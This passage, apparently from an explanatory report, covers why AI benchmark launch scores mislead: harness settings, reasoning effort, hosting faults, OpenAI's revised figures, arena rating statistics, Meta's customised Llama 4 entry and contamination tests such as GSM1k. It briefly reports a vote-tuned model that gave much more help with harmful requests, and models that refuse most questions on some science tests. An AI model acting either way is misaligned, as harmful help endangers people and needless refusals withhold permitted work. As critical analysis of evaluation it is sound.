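| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

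TNW pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. TNW recommends comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Later models show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both the standard and adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness. It is presumably the adapter score, because it is far above the standard one.

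| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Which model leads depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness and about two points lower in the adapter. ARC Prize's results table lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, so Sol's 7.78% appears in the same column as GPT-6.2's 100%. A reader who compares the two repeats the mistake that many outlets made in September.

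With enough help, models that did badly in the standard harness can also get near-perfect scores, and the benchmark then no longer separates them. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, say their harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% for a combination of two Claude models. In their harness, the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests the program against what happens. When a model scored below 80 on a game, they also reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

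The score that better predicts a user's results depends on their software. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, keep reasoning and use compaction, so the adapter score is the better guide for their users. The standard score is a better guide for a company whose own software discards the model's reasoning between steps. The standard score is also more useful for ranking models, because all of them are tested under the same conditions and their scores are still far apart. Neither score predicts much about ordinary work. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

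### What reasoning effort

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. The average task cost $0.98 at low effort and $10.04 at maximum, according to Artificial Analysis. Opus 5.5 led the index at maximum effort, but at low effort it scored one point less than Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, did at maximum.

Opus 5.5's score of 58 is not a useful guide for a buyer who wants to spend about a dollar per task. At roughly that price, Opus 5.5 scored 35, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort for $1.27. Opus 5.5 is therefore 20 points behind at a similar cost, even though it ranks three points ahead by score alone.

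Probably few people use the maximum setting for everyday work. It is expensive, and the default on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was "high", according to the how-to site All Things How. The site advised readers to choose higher levels only for tougher tasks. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show how many customers change the default. It also suggests that the typical user loses much less than 23 points, since "high" is well above "low".

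Claude Opus 5 scored lower when it ran at lower effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1720 on AA-Briefcase at maximum effort and 1606 at high effort. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer the maximum-effort work in about 66% of comparisons. On GDPval-AA, the model's rating was 407 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 91%. The model used roughly eight times as many output tokens at maximum effort as at low effort.

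Reporting the best score at any effort setting, as OpenAI does, nearly always raises the figure and makes it depend partly on luck. If a model's true score is the same at six settings and each measurement has a standard error of two points, the highest of the six will on average be about 2.5 points too high. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's 99.9% came from high effort, and Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort.

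### How many attempts

Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. On SRE-Bench, where models have to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI published both kinds of score:

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

Extra attempts can only raise this kind of score, but they help less than one might expect because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. If Sol's attempts had been independent and every task equally hard, Sol would have solved 1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴, or about 96%, of the tasks within four attempts.

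Astra leads Sol by 30 to 32 points whether both models are scored on one attempt or four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would show a misleading 43-point gap. On launch day, Willison fairly compared the four-attempt scores of both models, but Astra's single-attempt score of 88.0% is more relevant to a customer who runs the model once. A customer can benefit from four attempts only if they can recognise the correct one.

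### Which company hosted the model

The choice of host matters mainly for open-weight models. Epoch AI tested several of them on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found differences for every model. Some hosts rejected requests because they had received too many. Others returned empty answers or cut them off, sometimes because they allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch marked a question wrong after three failed attempts, so these failures lowered the scores even though the model might have answered correctly.

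Hosting faults affected GLM-4.6, the newest model that Epoch singled out, noticeably more than the established Qwen3. Epoch says this is typical of new releases and that engineers fix the faults over time. Evaluators want to test new models as soon as possible, when these faults are most common, so launch-week scores for open-weight models can be too low. This also affects comparisons with closed models. Epoch normally resolves such errors before it publishes a score, but a less careful evaluator might not notice them.

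A technical fault can also keep a setting from taking effect. When Epoch accessed gpt-oss through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts, the host Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who had requested high effort would have published a score under the wrong label.

Marking faults can distort scores just as much. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score about 25%. The model often failed to give its answer in the required format, and the marking software gave those answers no credit.

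### Which results the developer published

Leaving out a result changes the impression a table gives without changing any score in it. In an October 2026 article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. On GDPval-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs, Astra did worse than Sol.

The empty cells in OpenAI's table also matter, because it compares Astra with Fable 5.1 in only 17 of its 40 rows. Astra does better in 15 of those 17. One of the missing comparisons is on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, which Fable 5.1 led, though OpenAI may not have had that score in time. For three of the science tests, OpenAI says the comparison is missing because the Fable models refuse most of the questions.

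OpenAI published some unflattering results, including Astra's near-tie with Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and its loss on Humanity's Last Exam. A reader can check for omissions by looking for tests that appeared in the developer's previous launch table but not in the new one.

### The figures that OpenAI changed after launch

Even a careful reader of OpenAI's table could have come away with the wrong numbers, depending on the hour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, an article for Fortune, compared archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with five metrics changed. Several of the figures then changed again:

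| Figure | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench with new flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |

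Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%. Someone who copied the table at 5:20 p.m. would have recorded Astra leading Fable 5.1 by about 20 points, twice the lead in the first and latest versions. Most of these percentages match whole numbers of correct answers on a test of 41 problems, so Fable's highest and lowest scores are probably only four problems apart.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said its corrections were meant to give the best estimate of the results users could get. It wouldn't say why it had withdrawn the post, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also criticised the technical report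 on Astra for omitting even the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI wasn't surprised by late changes, but wanted companies to explain what they had changed.

Confusion over settings would explain the changes at least as well as deliberate inflation. Some changes made Astra look better, but others raised Anthropic's scores on HealthBench Professional, and all five figures in the table returned to their original values. The change to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result looks more like OpenAI selecting the better score. The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort, while the published post gave the higher figure from high effort.

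OpenAI's two explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score are hard to reconcile. It told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It now says in its announcement that the 5.5% is too low because the benchmark stopped Sol after 300 turns, a limit customers wouldn't face. Using 11.5% instead of 5.5% as Sol's score reduces Astra's lead on the new flaws from 33.5 points to 27.5, which is still larger than its lead on the original test.

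### Evaluators' commercial ties

When an outside evaluator runs the test, the developer no longer directly controls it, but the evaluator often depends on the developer for early access. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) disclosed that the company had "supported Meta with pre-release evaluation", and Artificial Analysis used similar words about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Early access lets an evaluator publish on launch day and test more settings. But the developer can use early access to reward evaluators it likes, and the version it supplies may differ from the one it releases.

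Money can create a similar dependence. Artificial Analysis offers advice and custom benchmarking to clients. The AI educator Andrew Ng has invested in it, according to a disclosure in *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from his company DeepLearning.AI. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an investor research piece, says that developers whose models Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations, and that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests. Sacra worries that people may suspect the payments of influencing the public ranking, but presents no evidence that the payments have done so.

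Arena says that it treats developers equally, that any developer can submit as many public and private versions as capacity allows, and that large companies simply submit more. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the site's earlier name, LMArena, added that the site had made this policy public in March 2024 and had always published results only for publicly available models. Even when applied equally, the policy helps the developers that have the most versions to test.

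Epoch AI says that philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking and allow it to evaluate models independently. It also discloses dedicated grants and commissioned work for some projects. OpenRouter, one of the services in Epoch's study of hosting faults, paid for the tests that ran on its platform. Epoch says it kept full editorial control, and the published findings include faults in OpenRouter's connections.

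OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes praise from staff at both ARC Prize and Epoch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, complained on launch day that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not". *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls this a sound marketing strategy that often misleads. But despite their early access, ARC Prize published the 62.7% beside the 99.9%, and Artificial Analysis announced on the same day that Astra was no better than its predecessor on the general index.

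## Comparing launch scores with votes in user preference arenas

A launch-week index score can be accurate and still not predict which model people will prefer. Preference arenas measure those preferences through blind votes. To compare an arena's ranking with an index, a reader needs to know how the arena turns votes into ratings and what makes people vote for an answer.

### How votes become ratings

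An arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that met weak opponents would look too good. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each model one rating, *R*, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If model A leads model B by 50 points, its expected win rate against B is 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%. A lead of 10 points gives 51%, 100 points gives 64% and 200 points gives 76%. A model can therefore top the ranking even though users prefer its closest rival's answers almost half the time.

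Arena's first ranking used Elo, which relies on the same formula as Bradley–Terry but updates the ratings after every vote. With a common setting, the winner of a vote between two equally rated models gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The result depends on the order of the votes, which makes Elo a noisy way to rank models, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) notes. Bradley–Terry uses all the votes together to find the ratings that make those votes most likely. Many people still call Arena's ratings Elo scores because the scale is the same.

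A single rating per model is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested it on Arena's votes and found that the same rating difference corresponds to different odds for different pairs of models, so the 57% is closer to an average than to a forecast for any particular pair. Ranking the models in a single order is easier to defend, because allowing for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, hardly improved the predictions.

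### How many votes a rating needs

For a model that wins about half of its *n* votes, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n. Near an even match, each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points, so the 95% interval is roughly ±681/√n:

| Votes | 95% interval, in rating points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 |
| 1,000 | ±22 |
| 3,000 | ±12 |
| 10,000 | ±7 |

Halving the confidence interval around a model's score takes four times as many votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. When two models have 1,000 votes each, the difference between their scores has an interval of about ±30 points, so a 50-point lead is probably real, but a 20-point lead may be due to chance.

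Small arenas often have too few votes to confirm or refute a benchmark. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) scored 18 models on how repetitive their writing was, then asked visitors to compare the same models' outputs. Each model had only 142 to 181 comparisons, which by this formula gives an interval of more than ±50 points. The researchers concluded that the visitors' ranking was too noisy to support or contradict their own.

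The interval around a rating accounts only for chance variation in the votes. A rating can also move because the arena changes which votes it counts. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These tend to involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that some scores would shift slightly. On 12 July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings in four of its rankings using only votes cast since 1 July, although the model had been in three of those rankings since 10 June.

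### Adjusting for length and style

People tend to vote for longer answers with more formatting, so Arena estimates how much style sways voters and removes that effect from the ratings. It measures four features of each answer: its length, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For each feature *f*, it calculates the relative difference between the two answers, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), and rescales the results so that different features are comparable. It then adds these differences, *z*, to the Bradley–Terry model:

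log-odds that A wins = ln(10) × (R_A − R_B) / 400 + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

The fitting procedure estimates the coefficients *c* together with the ratings. A model's adjusted rating then predicts how the model would do if both answers had the same style. In 2024, Arena's coefficient for length was 0.249, and the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. An answer that was one standard deviation longer, in relative terms, therefore had an advantage of about 43 rating points.

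LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the arena, found that after the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts with a version of ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025.

The adjustment can remove too much. A long answer may win because it is more complete, and the adjustment can't fully separate completeness from voters' taste for length. Arena acknowledged a similar problem when it extended the method to emoji and positive tone, since cheerful answers may also be better. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted rating is correct for every purpose, but comparing them shows how much a model's position depends on presentation.

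### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with the arena rating of a version it hadn't released. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That version ranked second, or fifth after the adjustment for style. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

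The arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta hadn't disclosed that the results didn't apply to the downloadable model.

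In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators criticised Meta, saying that its interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that it should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They also promised to change their rules. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the mixed reports about Llama 4 on hosting services that needed several days to set the models up properly. Hosting faults do affect new open-weight models, but they wouldn't explain why the two versions wrote in such different styles.

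The 30-place fall exaggerates the difference, because many of the models in between had nearly equal scores. Still, adjusting for style lowered the experimental version by only three places, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than the four features that Arena measured. Maverick's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose only from 49 to 50, after Artificial Analysis started accepting answers in another format. In this case, the arena's launch-week score was misleading, and the index was more stable.

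### The dispute over private testing

Three weeks after the launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Maverick was part of a wider problem. They analysed 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best result. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later accepted the paper.

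To measure how much developers benefit from choosing which score to publish, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The operators replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, as expected from chance. This is correct, and the two different versions' intervals also overlapped. But a developer who can publish the higher score benefits even when the difference is due to chance.

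The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. The paper gives conflicting figures for the gain in its simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. The operators objected in their technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result. The operators' own simulation of identical variants found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the standard calculation for the best of 50 noisy results gives about 14.

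These estimates describe different situations. If the variants are identical, the winner was merely lucky, and its advantage disappears as new votes come in. If the variants really differ, the developer can find the one that voters like most, and its advantage will persist. In a statement on X reported by The Decoder, the operators said it was a good thing if testing helped developers suit millions of people's preferences. That is true for readers who want to know what arena voters like, but for those who treat the rating as a measure of general ability, it is benchmark-specific tuning.

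Singh and colleagues tested this concern by training models on different amounts of arena data. When they raised the share of arena data in training from none to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of prompts from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. The operators objected that Arena-Hard differs from the arena itself because it has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment shows that training on arena data helps with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many places a developer could gain in the arena ranking.

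Access to this data was unequal. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of all comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. The operators said that they showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. They also disputed the paper's figures for open models, but the totals were close. The researchers' numbers add up to 38.6% of the data for open models, and the operators reported 40.9%. Unequal exposure makes the ratings of rarely shown models less certain and gives their developers less data to learn from, but it doesn't by itself raise a model's rating.

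Both sides had a stake. The paper disclosed that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that had entered its own models in the arena and believed the arena showed them too rarely. The arena has since become a business with annualised revenue of $100 million.

### Arena's current rules

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, would rule out a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer who wants a public rating for a model before its release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Any rating that relies on votes from before the release remains "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes.

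Arena also publishes a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for after finding that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though only 47 were officially retired. Arena still hasn't met their two main demands, which were to set a fixed limit on private variants and to require developers to publish the results. New and leading models may still appear more often than others, although Arena reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the ratings.

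Readers who find an arena rating in launch week can check for a "preliminary" label and, if there is one, return once it has been removed. By then, new votes will have removed most of the effect of chance on the rating. Readers still won't be able to tell from the votes how many variants the developer tried, or whether it chose among them for qualities that matter only in the arena.

### What voters reward

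In October 2026, *RSI Arena*, an experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues, compared votes with benchmark scores for ten assistants, which ten AI agents had each trained from the same NVIDIA base model. The researchers tested the assistants on 20 benchmarks and asked people to compare their answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For the main comparison, they calculated how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant each new assistant had closed on each of 12 benchmarks, then took the median.

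The rank correlation between this measure and the human ratings was 0.73. Epoch AI found the same median correlation between pairs of benchmarks, so the votes agreed with the benchmarks about as well as one benchmark typically agrees with another. With only ten models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Individual benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with votes |
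|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, marked by an AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers, marked by an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

The assistant trained by Muse Spark 1.3 had the best AIME score, 66.7, but came eighth of ten in the votes. Its long reasoning helped with competition problems, but it reached the length limit in 8.6% of its answers, and the arena had to prompt it for a final answer. Users were then left with short or forced replies.

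Voters favoured longer answers, which won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of unequal length. The longer answer won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. But adjusting for style only changed the votes' correlation with benchmarks from 0.73 to 0.72, so a preference for long answers explains little of the disagreement between benchmarks and people in this experiment. The tasks matter more, because most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format, while the voters judged whole answers to their own questions.

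The agents then received the votes on their models and had three more days to improve the models. Eight of the ten reduced their model's style-adjusted deficit against NVIDIA's assistant. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most, from 207 points behind to 35 behind, as its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Part of this gain was surely real, because many of its earlier answers were only about a sentence long. Another model gained 98 points without its answers getting longer.

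Across the ten models, changes in votes were not clearly related to changes in benchmark scores (correlation −0.19). The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters while its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the marking software required. It also gave much more help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Training on votes can evidently make a model more popular without making it more capable, and may make it less safe.

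AI judges matched these voters well, but they are a weaker substitute when the models are closer in quality. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* compared AI judges' rankings with Arena's text ranking and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.48, meaning the two rankings put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How much voters disagree

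An arena rating averages the preferences of whoever happens to vote, and different groups of people prefer different models. In the HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

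Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more popular with older people and still had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. One model can therefore be the clear overall favourite even though the places below it depend on who votes. If an arena's voters are mostly young, its ranking may be a poor guide for a service whose customers are mostly retired.

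*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reported far greater disagreement. The researchers ranked the models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in an early arena dataset. The average rank correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 using Elo and only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry. They concluded that the overall ranking fails to reflect most users' preferences.

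The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The average participant wrote 59 different prompts, and the dataset had 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of that person's comparisons. By the earlier formula, six votes give an interval of nearly ±280 points. Even if all 115 people had the same tastes, their individual rankings would have differed greatly by chance. Bradley–Terry is especially unstable with so few votes because a model that wins all its comparisons can receive an extremely high rating, while Elo moves each rating only a little per vote. This probably explains much of the difference between 0.04 and 0.43. HUMAINE's differences between age groups are smaller but more reliable, since each group contributed about 2,000 comparisons.

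### Reweighting benchmarks to match preferences

If benchmarks and people rank models differently, an evaluator could change how much each benchmark question counts until the rankings agree. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with question-level results from more than 4,000 models on five benchmarks. Its method, BenchAlign, gives each question a weight and adjusts the weights until the total score ranks the models in the preferred order. The researchers then checked whether the new weights could rank models that the method hadn't seen.

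For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlation with one measure of helpfulness rose from 0.15 to 0.71, and the share of pairs in the right order rose from 54% to 78%. The correlation with another measure reached only 0.33, and using just the most predictive task worked almost as well. Ordinary benchmark questions are therefore useful for predicting preferences, but how useful depends on whose preferences the evaluator wants to predict.

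The preferences in this study came from reward models, which are AI models trained to predict what people or other AI models like, so the method still needs to be tested against real votes. It also normally needs results from about 1,000 models. An index with such weights would agree with the arena by design, so anyone studying launch gaps could no longer treat that agreement as independent evidence that a model is good.

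### When a lower arena rank counts against the index

When a new model leads an index in launch week but ranks eighth in the arena a month later, readers should first check that both tested the same model at the same settings. For example, Artificial Analysis' score of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from maximum effort, while Arena's September text ranking lists the model at high effort. The gap should also be larger than the arena's confidence intervals and remain after adjustment for style.

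If the fall passes these checks, the next step is to see where the model lost votes. A fall is the strongest evidence against the index when the arena covers the same skill and voters can see whether the answer works. For example, if a model has one of the best coding scores but users keep preferring its rivals' web pages, the score may reflect contamination or tuning, or the tests may leave out something important about building web pages. The evidence is stronger if the fall appears among several groups of voters and in more than one coding category.

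A fall in the general text ranking is much weaker evidence. Scientific work makes up 25% of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, which has no test of everyday conversation. A model that is excellent at physics but curt in conversation should therefore do better on the index than in the arena, and both results can be correct. In the RSI Arena experiment, the Muse-trained model's eighth place was no reason to doubt its mathematics score. Buyers should give more weight to the votes if they want a chatbot and to the index if they want a research assistant.

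Sometimes a fall reflects the voters' limitations more than the model's. People can't easily judge research-level physics or notice a false statement on an unfamiliar subject. In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues also cite earlier research in which human ratings gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured assertive answers. A model that admits it doesn't know something avoids the penalty for a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience, but may lose votes to a model that confidently invents an answer. Arena has responded to this weakness with a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes, introduced in July 2026 according to its *Product Changelog*. If a model does badly in the ordinary ranking but well in that one, the index probably measured its accuracy correctly.

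## Comparing launch scores with private and newly written tests

An arena and an index may disagree because they measure different things, so an arena can't reliably show whether a benchmark score was inflated. Testing the model on new questions like the benchmark's is a more direct check. If the model does much worse on them than on equally hard public questions, its public score overstated its skill.

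### How a public test loses its meaning

The best-known problem is contamination. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that a model exposed to benchmark data during training can score unrealistically well by memorising it. Developers commonly filter out training text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but a reworded copy can get through.

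A score can also rise even if the model has never seen the test questions. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and if they release the one with the best score on a public test, they partly select for luck. Suppose 20 versions can each correctly answer 80% of a certain kind of question. On a test with 200 such questions, the best version would score about 85% on average if their errors were independent. Versions of one model tend to fail the same questions, so the real gain is usually smaller.

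Developers can also build training tasks that resemble the test. A model trained on thousands of similar word problems gets better at word problems, but its score may overstate how well it handles the same mathematics in another form. Choosing versions by score and training on similar tasks are both benchmark-specific tuning rather than contamination in the strict sense.

A new test that closely imitates the old one can expose memorised answers and lucky selection, because neither helps with new questions. It's much less likely to expose training on lookalike tasks, because that training helps on both tests. To detect such training, an evaluator needs to test the same ability in a different format, and then rule out the format itself as the reason for a lower score.

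### Measuring the drop

The basic measurement is a subtraction:

drop = score on the public test − score on a matched new test

A positive drop means that the public score was too high, and it corresponds to a negative launch gap. If the scores are *p₁* and *p₂* and the tests have *n₁* and *n₂* questions, the standard error of the drop is approximately

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With scores near 50%, each test needs almost 800 questions before the 95% interval narrows to ±5 points.

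Subtracting one score from the other works only if the two tests are equally hard. Scores dropped on OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench, for example, but the new flaws may have been harder to exploit. Competitions such as the AIME provide new questions every year, but these may also be harder or easier than the old ones.

### GSM1k: a copy of a popular mathematics test

GSM1k is the classic example of a carefully matched test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built it to imitate GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the questions without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one with a specified number of steps.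 Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the solver and the writer gave different answers. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed every review. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

They checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
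- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two older models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both tests.

The evidence on the tests' relative difficulty is weaker than the number of checks suggests. The timed exercise had only 14 participants, too few to detect a small difference. GPT-2, one of the older models, solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test, so it could hardly have done worse on a harder one. Comparing models with similar GSM8k scores is better evidence, because a harder test should lower all their scores by similar amounts. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored within a point of each other on GSM8k, but on GSM1k Llama dropped by 6.2 points and GPT-3.5 by only 0.9.

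These are some of the results, with drops calculated before rounding:

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 89.5% | 0.3 |
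| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

For a model like Llama 3 8B Instruct, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.4 points in either direction, so a single small drop means little. The pattern across all 63 models tested is much clearer, because 22 had drops so large that chance would produce them in only about 5% of models, or about three. Only two models gained by a comparable amount.

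Scores dropped most consistently for Microsoft's Phi models and for Mistral's models. All six Phi models did worse on GSM1k, by 3.8 points on average. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored about the same or slightly better on the new test.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' stable scores. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers favoured the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for just one model. GPT-4o could solve about 93% of the new problems, so memorising could have added at most seven points to its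 GSM8k score. A small drop therefore shows the score was accurate, but doesn't show whether the training data contained the test problems.

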